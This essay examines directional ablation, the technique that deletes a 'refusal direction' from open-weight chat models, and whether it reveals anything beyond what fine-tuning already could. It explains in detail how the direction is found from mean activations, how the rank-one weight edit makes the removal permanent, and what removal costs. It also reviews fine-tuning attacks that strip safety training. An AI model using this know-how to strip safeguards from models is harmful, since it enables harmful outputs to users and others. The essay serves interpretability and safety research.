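# Whether directional ablation reveals anything beyond what weight access already allows

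## Refusal training, model weights and directional ablation

Directional ablation suppresses a behaviour of a language model by deleting a single direction from the numbers the model computes as it runs. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used it on refusal, the trained behaviour of declining requests judged harmful, in 13 chat models that anyone can download. Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it, and researchers already knew that a little retraining removes refusal. The question is therefore whether the 2024 result is evidence about how deep safety training goes, or only an easier way to do what retraining could already do.

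### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities using weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same between uses. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Activations are the intermediate results of a run, computed anew from the weights and the input text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two downloadable models has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers, while the vector of activations passed from one layer to the next has only 2,880 entries per token.

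That vector is the residual stream. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. The stream for a token starts out as that token's embedding, a learned vector for the token. Each part of each layer then reads the stream through a linear map, computes a result, and adds it back to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, still use this picture, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts from it.

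Each layer writes to the stream by adding to it, so what one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Because this reading and writing is linear, Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space of the stream, rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The individual coordinates therefore have no special standing, and the model may represent a property of the text along a direction that mixes all 2,880 of them. Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts as directions. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for truth, sentiment, humour and the language of a text, which made refusal a natural concept to examine next.

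### How a chat model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. After this stage it continues whatever text it gets, and has no settled habit of answering requests or declining some of them. Developers train both habits in a second stage, post-training. They can train the model on example answers that include polite refusals of harmful requests. They can also use preference optimisation, in which people or another model compare candidate answers and training makes the preferred answer more probable. For its open models, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

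All of these methods change the model's weights. They do not add a separate refusal module or a list of forbidden topics that someone could find in the file and delete. The weights that produce grammar and arithmetic also produce refusals, so it was not obvious in advance that anyone could remove refusal without damaging the model's other abilities.

A content filter is a separate program that inspects a model's requests or answers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can apply a filter to every user, but whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to use one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on such models as trivial to disable. The remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, namely trained refusal and, in some cases, missing knowledge. OpenAI, for example, filtered harmful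 material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data for its open models. Directional ablation acts on trained refusal and cannot supply knowledge that the model never acquired.

### What holders of weights can do and API users cannot

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and outsiders can use the model only through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. The gap in ability has become fairly small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks.

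The difference in what outsiders can do is much larger. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes it using terms from software testing. Black-box access, which API users ordinarily have, lets a person design inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (how quickly the output would change with a small change in each weight) and the ability to train the model further. To get past a refusal, a user with black-box access has to find wording that works, while a user with white-box access can keep the same prompt and alter the model.

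Weight access here means the ability to read and change a model's parameters, and its activations as it runs. Some developers offer partial access by letting customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that safety training can therefore be removed without open weights, though removal is far cheaper with them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* also proposes "de facto white-box" access, which would let auditors run any procedure on a model indirectly but not copy its parameters. Someone can therefore be able to intervene inside a model without possessing its weights, although members of the public nearly always have both or neither.

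Once a developer has released weights, it cannot take them back. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer also cannot make users adopt a corrected version. OpenAI wrote of its own release that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model adversarially, as an attacker might, which makes sense only if one expects somebody to remove the refusals. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability or for cyber capability.

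### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new examples. Full fine-tuning starts from the model's existing weights, Φ₀, and adjusts all of them in many small steps, each of which makes the answers in the examples slightly more probable. The resulting weights are Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, ΔΦ takes a lot of computation to produce and a lot of space to store.

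*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that most people now use, which needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each original d × k weight matrix W₀ and learns only an addition BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. The rank of the addition, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output, is at most r. With r = 1, the addition can change the output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

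GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues tested, has matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers each. A rank-one addition to such a matrix takes 12,288 + 12,288 = 24,576 numbers. The researchers found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, and that LoRA could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and store the sum, which gives a model of the same size and speed as the original.

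"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" showed in 2021 that a very low-rank change to the weights can alter a large model's behaviour considerably. Its tasks, such as turning questions into database queries, were unrelated to safety, but the finding bears on how surprising it is that ablating a single direction can disable refusal, as reported in 2024.

### The refusal direction and its removal

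Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in the residual stream by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. At a chosen layer and token position, they averaged the activations over a set of harmful instructions to get μ and over a set of harmless instructions to get ν. The difference r = μ − ν points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length one with the same direction.

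In an invented two-dimensional example, the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), so r = (3, 4). The length of r is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Directional ablation replaces every activation x by

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

The dot product r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along r̂. The formula subtracts that multiple of r̂ from x, which leaves the part of x at right angles to r̂ unchanged. If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6) gives x' = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂ because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. In a stream of 2,880 dimensions, the operation removes one dimension and doesn't change the other 2,879.

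The harmful average (4, 5) has a component of 6.4 along r̂, and the harmless average (1, 1) has a component of 1.4. Ablation maps both to the same point, (0.16, −0.12), because they differ only along r and the formula removes the component along r. Individual harmful and harmless requests can still differ in other directions, and the model may still use those differences. Only an experiment can show whether the model still refuses once the average difference is gone.

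So far this is an intervention on activations, which someone has to repeat at every layer and every token for as long as the model runs. Arditi and colleagues prove that a permanent change to the weights has exactly the same effect. Suppose the stream has no component along r̂ at some point, and a layer then adds an output Wt to it, where t is what the layer has computed and W is the matrix that writes the result into the stream. The stream can acquire a component along r̂ only if Wt has one. Replace W by

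W' = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

and it never will. The new formula is the old one applied to each column of W: in the toy case, a column (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6). Every output of the layer is a weighted sum of such columns, so no output can have a component along r̂. If all the matrices that write to the stream have this form, the stream never contains the direction at all. People who share modified models online call this permanent version abliteration.

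The subtracted term is a column vector, r̂, times a row vector, r̂ᵀW, so it is a rank-one matrix. Subtracting it has the same form as a LoRA addition with r = 1, B = −r̂ and A = r̂ᵀW. The only difference is that LoRA finds B and A by training on examples of the answers someone wants, whereas ablation calculates them from two averages and a formula.

Each part of the procedure also depends on weight access. Computing μ and ν requires reading activations, and deleting the direction requires overwriting activations or editing weights. An ordinary API user can do neither. Ablation is therefore one use of weight access, as fine-tuning is, and the question becomes whether one use is more informative than another.

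### The design of the 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Six were trained to refuse through fine-tuning on examples and seven through preference optimisation. This variety matters because a direction found in only one family, or after only one kind of training, could have been a result of how a particular developer trained its models.

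For each model, the team computed mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The differences between the two means at every layer and at several token positions gave them many candidate directions. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose one direction per model, looking for one that reduced refusal when removed, produced refusal when added, and otherwise had little effect on the model. Because they chose the direction for these effects, success on the same instructions would have shown little, so they kept the final test instructions separate from all the earlier ones.

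In the removal test, they checked whether the model needs the direction in order to refuse. They ablated it at all layers and token positions and gave the model 100 new harmful instructions in ten categories, including harassment, fraud and disinformation. In the addition test, they checked whether the direction's presence is enough to make the model refuse. They added r to the stream at a single layer, left the model otherwise intact, and gave it 100 harmless instructions. With the toy numbers, addition moves the average harmless activation from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the harmful average.

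Across the 13 models, removing the direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful instructions, and adding it caused refusal of harmless ones.

The team scored answers in two ways because neither was reliable alone. The refusal score was based on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score came from a separate model trained to recognise harmful content. The scores can disagree. For example, one modified model was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat and replied that there is none, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. With 100 instructions per test, the standard error on any rate is at most five percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

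The team named the "refusal direction", r, for what happens when they remove or add it, not for a concept they claim it represents. They built r by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, rather than refusals with compliant answers, and they say it might represent something like "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name.

The sample also contains no closed model, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to proprietary, larger or later models. None of the 13 models had gone through deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its open models a year later. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as an existence proof that each model they examined has a direction of this kind, and say their method for finding it is probably not the best one.

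## The argument that ablation adds nothing to fine-tuning

The people who developed directional ablation were among the first to play down its practical novelty. In April 2024, two months before their paper, they published a preview on an online forum for AI safety researchers, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They wrote there that they did not expect the method to create new risks, because it was "already widely known" that cheap fine-tuning takes away a chat model's safeguards. A critic can extend that remark into an argument that the method taught researchers nothing new either:

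1. Weight access lets anyone remove refusal by cheap fine-tuning.
2. Researchers knew this before 2024.
3. Ablation brings a model to the same end state as fine-tuning.
4. So ablation shows only that there is a cheaper route to that state.

This redundancy argument goes further than the team did. They accepted that ablation gives an attacker little, but they also wrote that it validated their findings about the model's internals and was further evidence that safety training is fragile. Someone deciding whether publishing the method is dangerous needs to know only what state it leaves a model in, but someone who wants to know how deep safety training goes may also care how the method produced that state. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the first three statements unless we also assume that removing a behaviour can teach researchers only that removal is possible and what it costs.

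### Three meanings of "removable"

The claim that weight access lets anyone remove refusal can mean three things. Here θ denotes the released weights, R(θ) the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and A(θ) its score on some test of its other abilities.

- Some set of weights θ' exists for which R(θ') is close to zero.
- Someone can get from θ to such a θ' at a cost below some limit k.
- Someone can do so at a cost below k, and A(θ') is lower than A(θ) by no more than a small margin ε.

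The claim that θ' exists is trivially true. If every weight is zero, the model gives every next token the same probability, so it produces gibberish and refuses nothing. It also can't do arithmetic or write French, so the existence of θ' shows nothing specific to safety training. The preview points out a more realistic example for the 13 models in the 2024 experiments, whose base models, the versions without safety training, were already public. But a base model is a poor replacement for a chat model that has stopped refusing, because nobody has trained it to answer requests.

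The claim that cheap fine-tuning removes refusal is informative only if the model's abilities must survive, since overwriting the weight file with zeros also removes refusal and costs almost nothing. With that requirement, the claim could have been false. Refusal shares its weights with everything else the model does, so training it away might have ruined the model's other abilities, and some researchers have since tried to build models in which this happens. The claim is therefore incomplete unless it states how much the training costs and how much ability is left.

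Pranav Gade, who worked on one of the early demonstrations, said he had been quite sure that removal would succeed to some degree, because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, works well. He did not know what resources it would take. He saw the result partly as a baseline for people making decisions, since it showed how much removal a given amount of resources could achieve, and later work could look for more efficient methods. He, at least, hardly doubted that θ' existed, and he used the experiments to find out about k.

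### What researchers knew from fine-tuning

Arditi et al. cite 2023 studies by Qi et al., Yang et al. and Lermen et al., which found that further training on harmful examples cheaply undoes a chat model's safety training. Lermen et al. did this with LoRA, which makes a low-rank addition to the weights. A critic can therefore argue that even the small size of the change was not new, because researchers had removed refusal with low-rank additions some months before anyone removed it with a rank-one subtraction.

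That is enough to establish the second step as a statement about specialists. The early results' implications for abilities are less clear. A later survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), measures the loss of safety separately from the loss of performance. The researchers gave safety training to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had none, so that they could track what happened to it afterwards. They then trained the model on an ordinary classification task, varying the share of harmful examples in the training data, and did the same with a copy that had never received safety training.

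Both copies gave more harmful answers as the share of harmful examples rose. The safety-trained copy was slightly more resistant, but the resistance seemed to break down once the share was high enough. Accuracy on the classification task hardly changed. The model also got better at predicting harmful answers that were not in its training data, so it was not just repeating the examples it had seen.

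These results support the claim that removal is easy more firmly than the claim that abilities stay intact. The accuracy figure covers only the task the model was learning, so it shows that harmful examples did not interfere with learning that task, but not whether the model became worse at, say, arithmetic or translation. The safety training also used only 1,000 examples, so removal might take longer on a commercial chat model. On the other hand, Huang and colleagues consider a customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, where the provider controls the training procedure and can inspect the data. Someone who holds the weights faces neither obstacle.

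OpenAI, at least, seems to have planned for fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals and leaves its abilities intact. In 2025 it tested an adversarially trained version of its open model, which it would have had much less reason to do if it had expected fine-tuning to ruin those abilities too.

### Ablation and fine-tuning on the same model

The paper includes a comparison between ablation and fine-tuning that was not in the preview. It appears in an appendix and covers the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 243 pairs of harmful instructions and answers, which took about ten minutes, and compared the result with an ablated copy and the original.

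| Version of Llama 3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on the original model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.195 |
| Ablated | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.273 |

The refusal score is the share of the model's answers that contain stock refusal phrases, and the other score is the share classed as harmless. The two methods have nearly the same refusal score. If the test used 100 harmful instructions, as the team's main removal tests did, the ablated model refused one and the fine-tuned model refused none.

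The seven-point difference in safety scores may be due to chance rather than an advantage of fine-tuning as a method of removal. If the two sets of 100 answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points, so the gap is roughly one and a half standard errors. The samples are not quite independent, however, because both models would have answered the same instructions. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how far their harmless answers overlap, which the totals do not show. If the fine-tuned model's eight harmless answers were all to instructions that the ablated model also answered harmlessly, the models would differ on seven instructions, all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time. If there was no overlap, they would differ on 23 instructions, split 15 to 8, and chance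 would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.

The last column gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Here the text, which the paper calls "on-distribution", consists of answers the original model wrote, so the original model predicts it well. Its loss of 0.195 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.195), or about 82%, per token. The typical probability is about 81% for the ablated model and about 76% for the fine-tuned model.

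The ablated model stayed considerably closer than the fine-tuned model to the way the original answers. Relative to the original, ablation adds 0.018 to the loss per token and fine-tuning adds 0.078, a little more than four times as much. These differences add up over a whole answer. Over 100 tokens, the ablated model would on average give the original's exact wording about a sixth of the probability that the original gave it, and the fine-tuned model would give it about 1/2,400.

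This difference measures resemblance, though, which is only loosely connected with ability. A model that has learned to give the same correct information in a different style will have a higher loss on the old wording. Fine-tuning on 243 answers teaches the model their style as well as the willingness to give them, and the change in style could account for some or all of the extra loss. To find out whether the fine-tuned model had become less capable, both models would need to take tests of knowledge and reasoning, which A(θ) stands for in the definition above.

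The team used a single fine-tuning run on one model as a reference point and did not search for the best way of fine-tuning. The comparison is still quite good evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusal as thoroughly as ablation does, at least from this model, since a more careful run would be unlikely to do worse. It is much weaker evidence that ablation keeps the model closer to the original. Training for less time, or including ordinary answers among the examples, might reduce the loss from fine-tuning a good deal. A better way of finding the direction might also improve the figures for ablation.

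The redundancy argument depends only on the better supported of these two claims, so the third step is about right for Llama 3 8B if "the same end state" means that the model no longer refuses harmful requests under the test conditions.

The argument is less secure under other conditions. Operators of chat models often put a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's message. Llama 2's developer supplied a default system prompt, and when Arditi and colleagues tested ablated Llama 2 models with it, ablation succeeded much less often than without it. One possible reason is that an ablated model can still follow instructions, including an instruction to decline certain requests. This offers little protection, because whoever runs a downloaded model can leave the system prompt out. But it shows that an ablated model may keep some capacity to decline that the ordinary test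 does not reveal. A model fine-tuned to comply might or might not keep that capacity. The comparison on Llama 3 8B cannot settle this for Llama 2, and the answer could well depend on the training examples.

The comparison also covers only the models' behavior, and two models can give equally compliant answers while computing them differently. Huang and colleagues did look inside their fine-tuned model, measuring how far its activations on the same safety examples moved during fine-tuning. The distance grew with the share of harmful data, and they suggest that this drift may help explain the loss of safety. But they measured only the size of the shift, not its direction. An activation that moves from (4, 5) to (1, 1) and one that moves from (4, 5) to (8, 2) both move 5 units, but at right angles to each other. So their measurement can't show whether fine-tuning removes refusal by suppressing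 the same direction that ablation deletes or by some other change.

### Whether ablation is the cheaper route

According to the redundancy argument, ablation's one advantage over fine-tuning is that it is cheaper, but this is less certain than one might expect. The preview described ablation as "even simpler and cheaper" than fine-tuning, and there is a good case that it is simpler. Fine-tuning for this purpose requires examples of harmful answers, which somebody has to write or find, while ablation needs only instructions. The team used 320 instructions per model, including those for choosing the direction. That is more than the 243 examples in the fine-tuning run, but none of the instructions came with an answer.

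Ablation also needs less memory than fine-tuning. Training requires a backward pass, which works back from the error in the model's output to find how each trainable weight should change, and the computer has to keep many intermediate results in memory to do this. Finding a refusal direction only requires running the model forwards and averaging some activations. A machine that can barely hold the model may therefore be able to do ablation but not fine-tuning.

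The two methods differ little in price, however. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of ablating a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, and *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that fine-tuning can remove the safety training of a model that size for a similarly trivial sum. Both figures are upper limits from different teams using different equipment, so they do not show which method is cheaper. They do make it hard to argue that the cost of fine-tuning was ever much of a barrier to anyone with access to suitable hardware.

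The critic's argument does not depend much on ablation requiring fewer resources than fine-tuning. If the two methods require about the same resources, ablation shows only that there is another way to reach a known outcome, which is an even more modest conclusion than the original one. In the critic's view, ablation is weak evidence because it shows nothing beyond this.

### The dispute over baselines

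Several researchers argued about that word in the comments under the preview. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, wrote that it was interpretability work first and safety work only indirectly. The aim was to check whether insights about a model's internals were correct by seeing if they could do something useful on a real task, and he tentatively thought the project had succeeded. One commenter objected that removing refusal might be a real task, but the method was not a useful improvement on existing ways of doing it. This commenter therefore saw no reason to revise their suspicion that the techniques were fake and the picture of the model wrong.

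The objection has some force as a general rule for interpretability, because it is easy to tell a plausible story about a model's internals and hard to check whether it is true. Another commenter suggested testing a theory by using it to do something hard and new on a real system that existing knowledge and techniques could not do. Success would show that the theory was at least partly right, even if its details were wrong. Ablation does not meet that standard, because fine-tuning could already do the same job.

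Rohin Shah disagreed that the result carried no weight. He argued that researchers who look for anything interpretable in a model will find something, and may only be finding what is easy to find, whereas this team had picked one of a fairly small number of practically important behaviours and done something interesting with it. He agreed that this did not amount to beating a well-tuned baseline, but thought it should rule out some of the more dismissive explanations of interpretability results. One respondent accepted that this made the results slightly better.

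The participants also disagreed about how ablation compares with fine-tuning in practice. Nanda said that a cheaper way of removing safeguards than fine-tuning was a real result, though he wanted more benchmarking before claiming with confidence that ablation was cheaper, and he did not regard it as a qualitative improvement on what fine-tuning could do. A sceptic doubted that anyone who started with no favourite technique and fine-tuned carefully would choose ablation. Somebody else asked for evidence that fine-tuning, alone or combined with ablation, was better. Nanda answered that the team had not really engaged with the question. He guessed that ablation would be superior mainly where memory or computing power was scarce, but said the answer mattered little to him because he would count a new technique that was a bit worse than fine-tuning as a partial victory.

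He later cited the example of Simon Lermen, one of the researchers behind the early fine-tuning work, who had used ablation on a large Llama 3 model for his own project although Lermen plainly knew how to fine-tune. This is some evidence that ablation is convenient, but it is weaker because Lermen had help from Andy Arditi, the paper's first author, and a method is easier to use with its inventor's help. Many other people have since chosen ablation, but its popularity is also better evidence of how easy it is to use than of how it would compare with carefully tuned fine-tuning.

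Judged by the sceptics' own test, the comparison that later appeared in the paper mostly supports them. An unoptimised fine-tuning run removed refusal from Llama 3 8B at least as well as ablation did. Ablation's only advantage was that it stayed closer to the original model, which is the advantage that better fine-tuning could most easily reduce. The comparison therefore gives little support for valuing the 2024 result because it beats fine-tuning.

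Shah's reply concerns how the team reached its result, so it does not depend on the outcome of the comparison. The history in the preview partly supports him. The team chose refusal at the outset, so they did not search through behaviours until one happened to suit their method, which is the kind of selection Shah wanted to exclude. But they did change methods, which counts against him. They first looked for a circuit, a set of specific components in the model that together produce refusal, and turned to directions after finding a rough outline of one that gave them little insight. A reader who hears only about the method that worked will be somewhat too impressed by it. Still, the hypothesis that a single direction was instrumental in refusal implied that both the removal test and the addition test would succeed, and either could have failed however well fine-tuning worked.

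## What alignment depth means and when removal is evidence about it

Researchers use "deep" and "shallow" in at least five senses when they describe safety training. It may count as deep if it shapes the whole answer and not just the opening words, involves many of the model's weights, takes a lot of effort to remove, or builds on something the model learned in pretraining, or if the model reasons its way to a refusal. Safety training can be deep in one sense and shallow in another, so whether successful ablation shows that it is shallow depends on which sense is meant.

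### Opening words, weights and cost

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi et al. (2024) argued that safety training mainly affects the probabilities of the first few output tokens, according to the summary in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). In the extreme case, where training only made openings such as "I'm sorry" more probable after a harmful request, the model would refuse in ordinary use, but an answer that got past its first few words would continue as if the model had received no safety training.

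Successful ablation neither confirms nor refutes this, because it deletes the direction at every token position in both the request and the answer. It would remove a refusal that exists only in the opening words, but also one that the model would have returned to halfway through. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since training on complete answers changes the probabilities of both early and late tokens. To measure this kind of depth, researchers have to examine early and late tokens separately.

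Two smaller observations by Arditi and colleagues bear on alignment depth. The ablated Llama 3 8B still repeated a standard refusal sentence when asked, so ablation had not simply blocked the words. An ablated Qwen model opened one answer by saying that it could not help with illegal activities, then gave a harmful answer anyway. This suggests that ablation had removed something that governs more than an answer's opening words, though it is only one example.

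Depth can also mean the number of weights involved. Wei et al. (2024) found that removing certain neurons and low-rank parts of the weight matrices weakens a model's safety behaviour while leaving the model useful. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, gives Wei et al.'s estimate of the safety-critical part as about 3% of the parameters and 2.5% of the rank. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% is still 210 million.

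Directional ablation removes one direction from the activations, so its success doesn't show that safety behaviour depends on a small set of weights. The permanent version edits every matrix that writes to the residual stream, in every layer. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60 parts of a model each add 0.1 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the total reaches 5. Safety training would then involve weights in all 60 parts, but ablation would still stop the model refusing, because it removes the total. Fine-tuning with LoRA is no better as a test, because LoRA limits the rank of the change without showing where the safety behaviour was. To locate it, researchers have to confine their edits to chosen weights, as Wei et al. did.

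If depth means how much work it takes to remove alignment, the redundancy argument is right. The ten-minute fine-tuning run had already set a low upper limit on that work, and ablation gives about the same limit. Even if ablation had failed, the conclusion would have changed little, because fine-tuning would still have taken only ten minutes.

### The direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues also tested whether the refusal direction exists before safety training. They took the refusal directions from four chat models, ran the corresponding base models on harmful and harmless instructions, and measured the cosine similarity between the base models' activations and those directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in the base models, as it was in the chat models.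 The team concluded that the direction already exists in the base models and that safety training repurposes it for refusal.

On this account, refusal is only partly deep in origin, because the model learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in pretraining but learned to decline the harmful ones later.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that later training changes the refusal direction, which complicates this. They computed a separate refusal direction for each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version that other developers had fine-tuned on example answers, and the finished chat model. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two. Ablating the base model's direction in the chat model lowered refusal of harmful prompts only from 98% to 95%, whereas ablating the chat model's own direction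 lowered it to 1%. Tests on a Qwen and a Gemma model led them to the same conclusion.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different measurements. Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional case, that the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0) and that harmful and harmless activations in the base model differ on average by (1, 5). Measuring the base model's activations along (1, 0), as Arditi and colleagues did, would show that the harmful ones are further along it on average. Computing the base model's own direction, as Du and colleagues did, would give (1, 5), whose cosine similarity with (1, 0) is only about 0.2. Du and colleagues also picked the most effective direction for each version from all layers and token positions, so the directions they compared may come from different layers or positions.

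Du and colleagues' base model also produced refusal phrases for 21% of harmful prompts. Ablating its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 prompts. Adding the same direction raised refusal of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. The most plausible reading is that pretraining teaches the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, partly along the eventual refusal direction, and that later training determines which direction refusal depends on.

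All of this evidence comes from comparing base models with chat models, not from the success of removal. Du and colleagues also found a direction that separates true statements from false ones and is nearly the same in the base and chat models. Intervening on it changed the models' answers. Interventions can therefore work on directions formed in pretraining as well as on those altered by later training, so their success doesn't show when a direction formed. Successful fine-tuning doesn't show this either, since further training can override both old and recent behaviors.

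### Models that reason before they answer

The 13 models in the 2024 experiments answer without first writing a chain of thought, so whatever leads them to refuse must happen before or during the answer. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering, and a refusal could form anywhere in that reasoning. Ablating the 2024 models therefore gave no information about whether refusal is deep in the sense of depending on a chain of thought.

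Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for such dependence in four open-weight reasoning models, using 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. An automatic evaluator scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the outcome depends on the chain as well as the prompt, answers that share a chain should resemble one another more than answers to the same prompt in general. In the extreme case, every answer after one chain scores 0 and every answer after another scores 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5 across all these answers and zero within each chain.

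Fixing the chain reduced the spread substantially in all four models, so the chain influences refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, partly because this model refuses most of these prompts whatever it writes first.

However, a chain of thought can influence an answer without the model deliberating. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which the chain made the most difference and regenerated the answers from successively later points in it. For a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether the model complied. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. This looks much like the shallowness that Qi et al. described, but at the start of the reasoning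 instead of the start of the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about a written safety policy, the outcome was settled more gradually. Its refusals therefore seem more likely to depend on reasoning, at least on these selected prompts.

Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four models, though less reliably than in models that do not reason before answering. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%, so a model that had scored 80% would fall to between 56% and 76%. In the 2024 experiments, the average loss on most standard tests was under 1%. Ablation therefore partly failed on some reasoning models under the definition of removability that requires a model's other abilities to survive.

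One explanation is that refusal in these models shares more of its machinery with reasoning. Another is that long chains of thought are fragile, so constantly interfering with the activations produces small errors that accumulate, whatever the deleted direction represents. Ablating directions unrelated to refusal and measuring the loss would help distinguish the two explanations. Fine-tuning is again less informative, because further training could teach a model either to reason towards a different conclusion or to ignore its reasoning, and both would count as success.

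### How far a successful removal should change a belief

A result supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that the result is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the result's probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. Multiplying the earlier odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds.

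In an example with invented probabilities, someone begins with even odds on whether a model's safety training is shallow or deep, in whichever sense interests them. They think fine-tuning will remove refusal with probability 0.99 if the training is shallow and 0.95 if it is deep. If fine-tuning succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and their probability of "shallow" rises from 50% to 51%. They learn almost nothing because they expected success either way. They would learn far more from a failure, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and would cut their probability of "shallow" from 50% to 17%.

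Now somebody tries ablation on the same model. The probabilities that matter are those of success given that fine-tuning has already worked, because a model that gives way to one method may be more likely to give way to another. Starting from 51%, two people who differ only in how often they expect ablation to work on deep training will draw different conclusions:

| Invented probability that ablation succeeds | Likelihood ratio of success | Probability of "shallow" after success | Probability of "shallow" after failure |
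|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 if shallow, 0.60 if deep | 1.50 | 61% | 21% |
| 0.90 if shallow, 0.88 if deep | 1.02 | 52% | 46% |

Ablation is a real test at 0.60, but at 0.88 it repeats the fine-tuning result in another form and is nearly redundant.

Counting models does not settle the disagreement. Someone who accepts 0.90 and 0.60 might treat the 13 models as independent tests and raise 1.5 to the 13th power, getting a ratio of about 195 and near certainty that safety training is shallow. With 0.90 and 0.88, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.3 and a probability of 58%. But the tests were not independent, because the 13 models belong to five families whose developers used similar architectures and training methods. If ablation works on one Qwen model, it will probably work on the next. Counting each family once lowers the probabilities to 89% and 54%.

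So most of the dispute comes down to how often ablation would succeed on a model whose safety training really was deep.

### Reasons to expect success either way

Nanda later wrote that he had already considered it "standard wisdom" that most concepts are single directions, and that he had been wrong to think the paper wasn't a big deal. If models store most concepts this way regardless of how they learned them, refusal would also be a single direction after deep training, and a figure like 0.88 would be about right.

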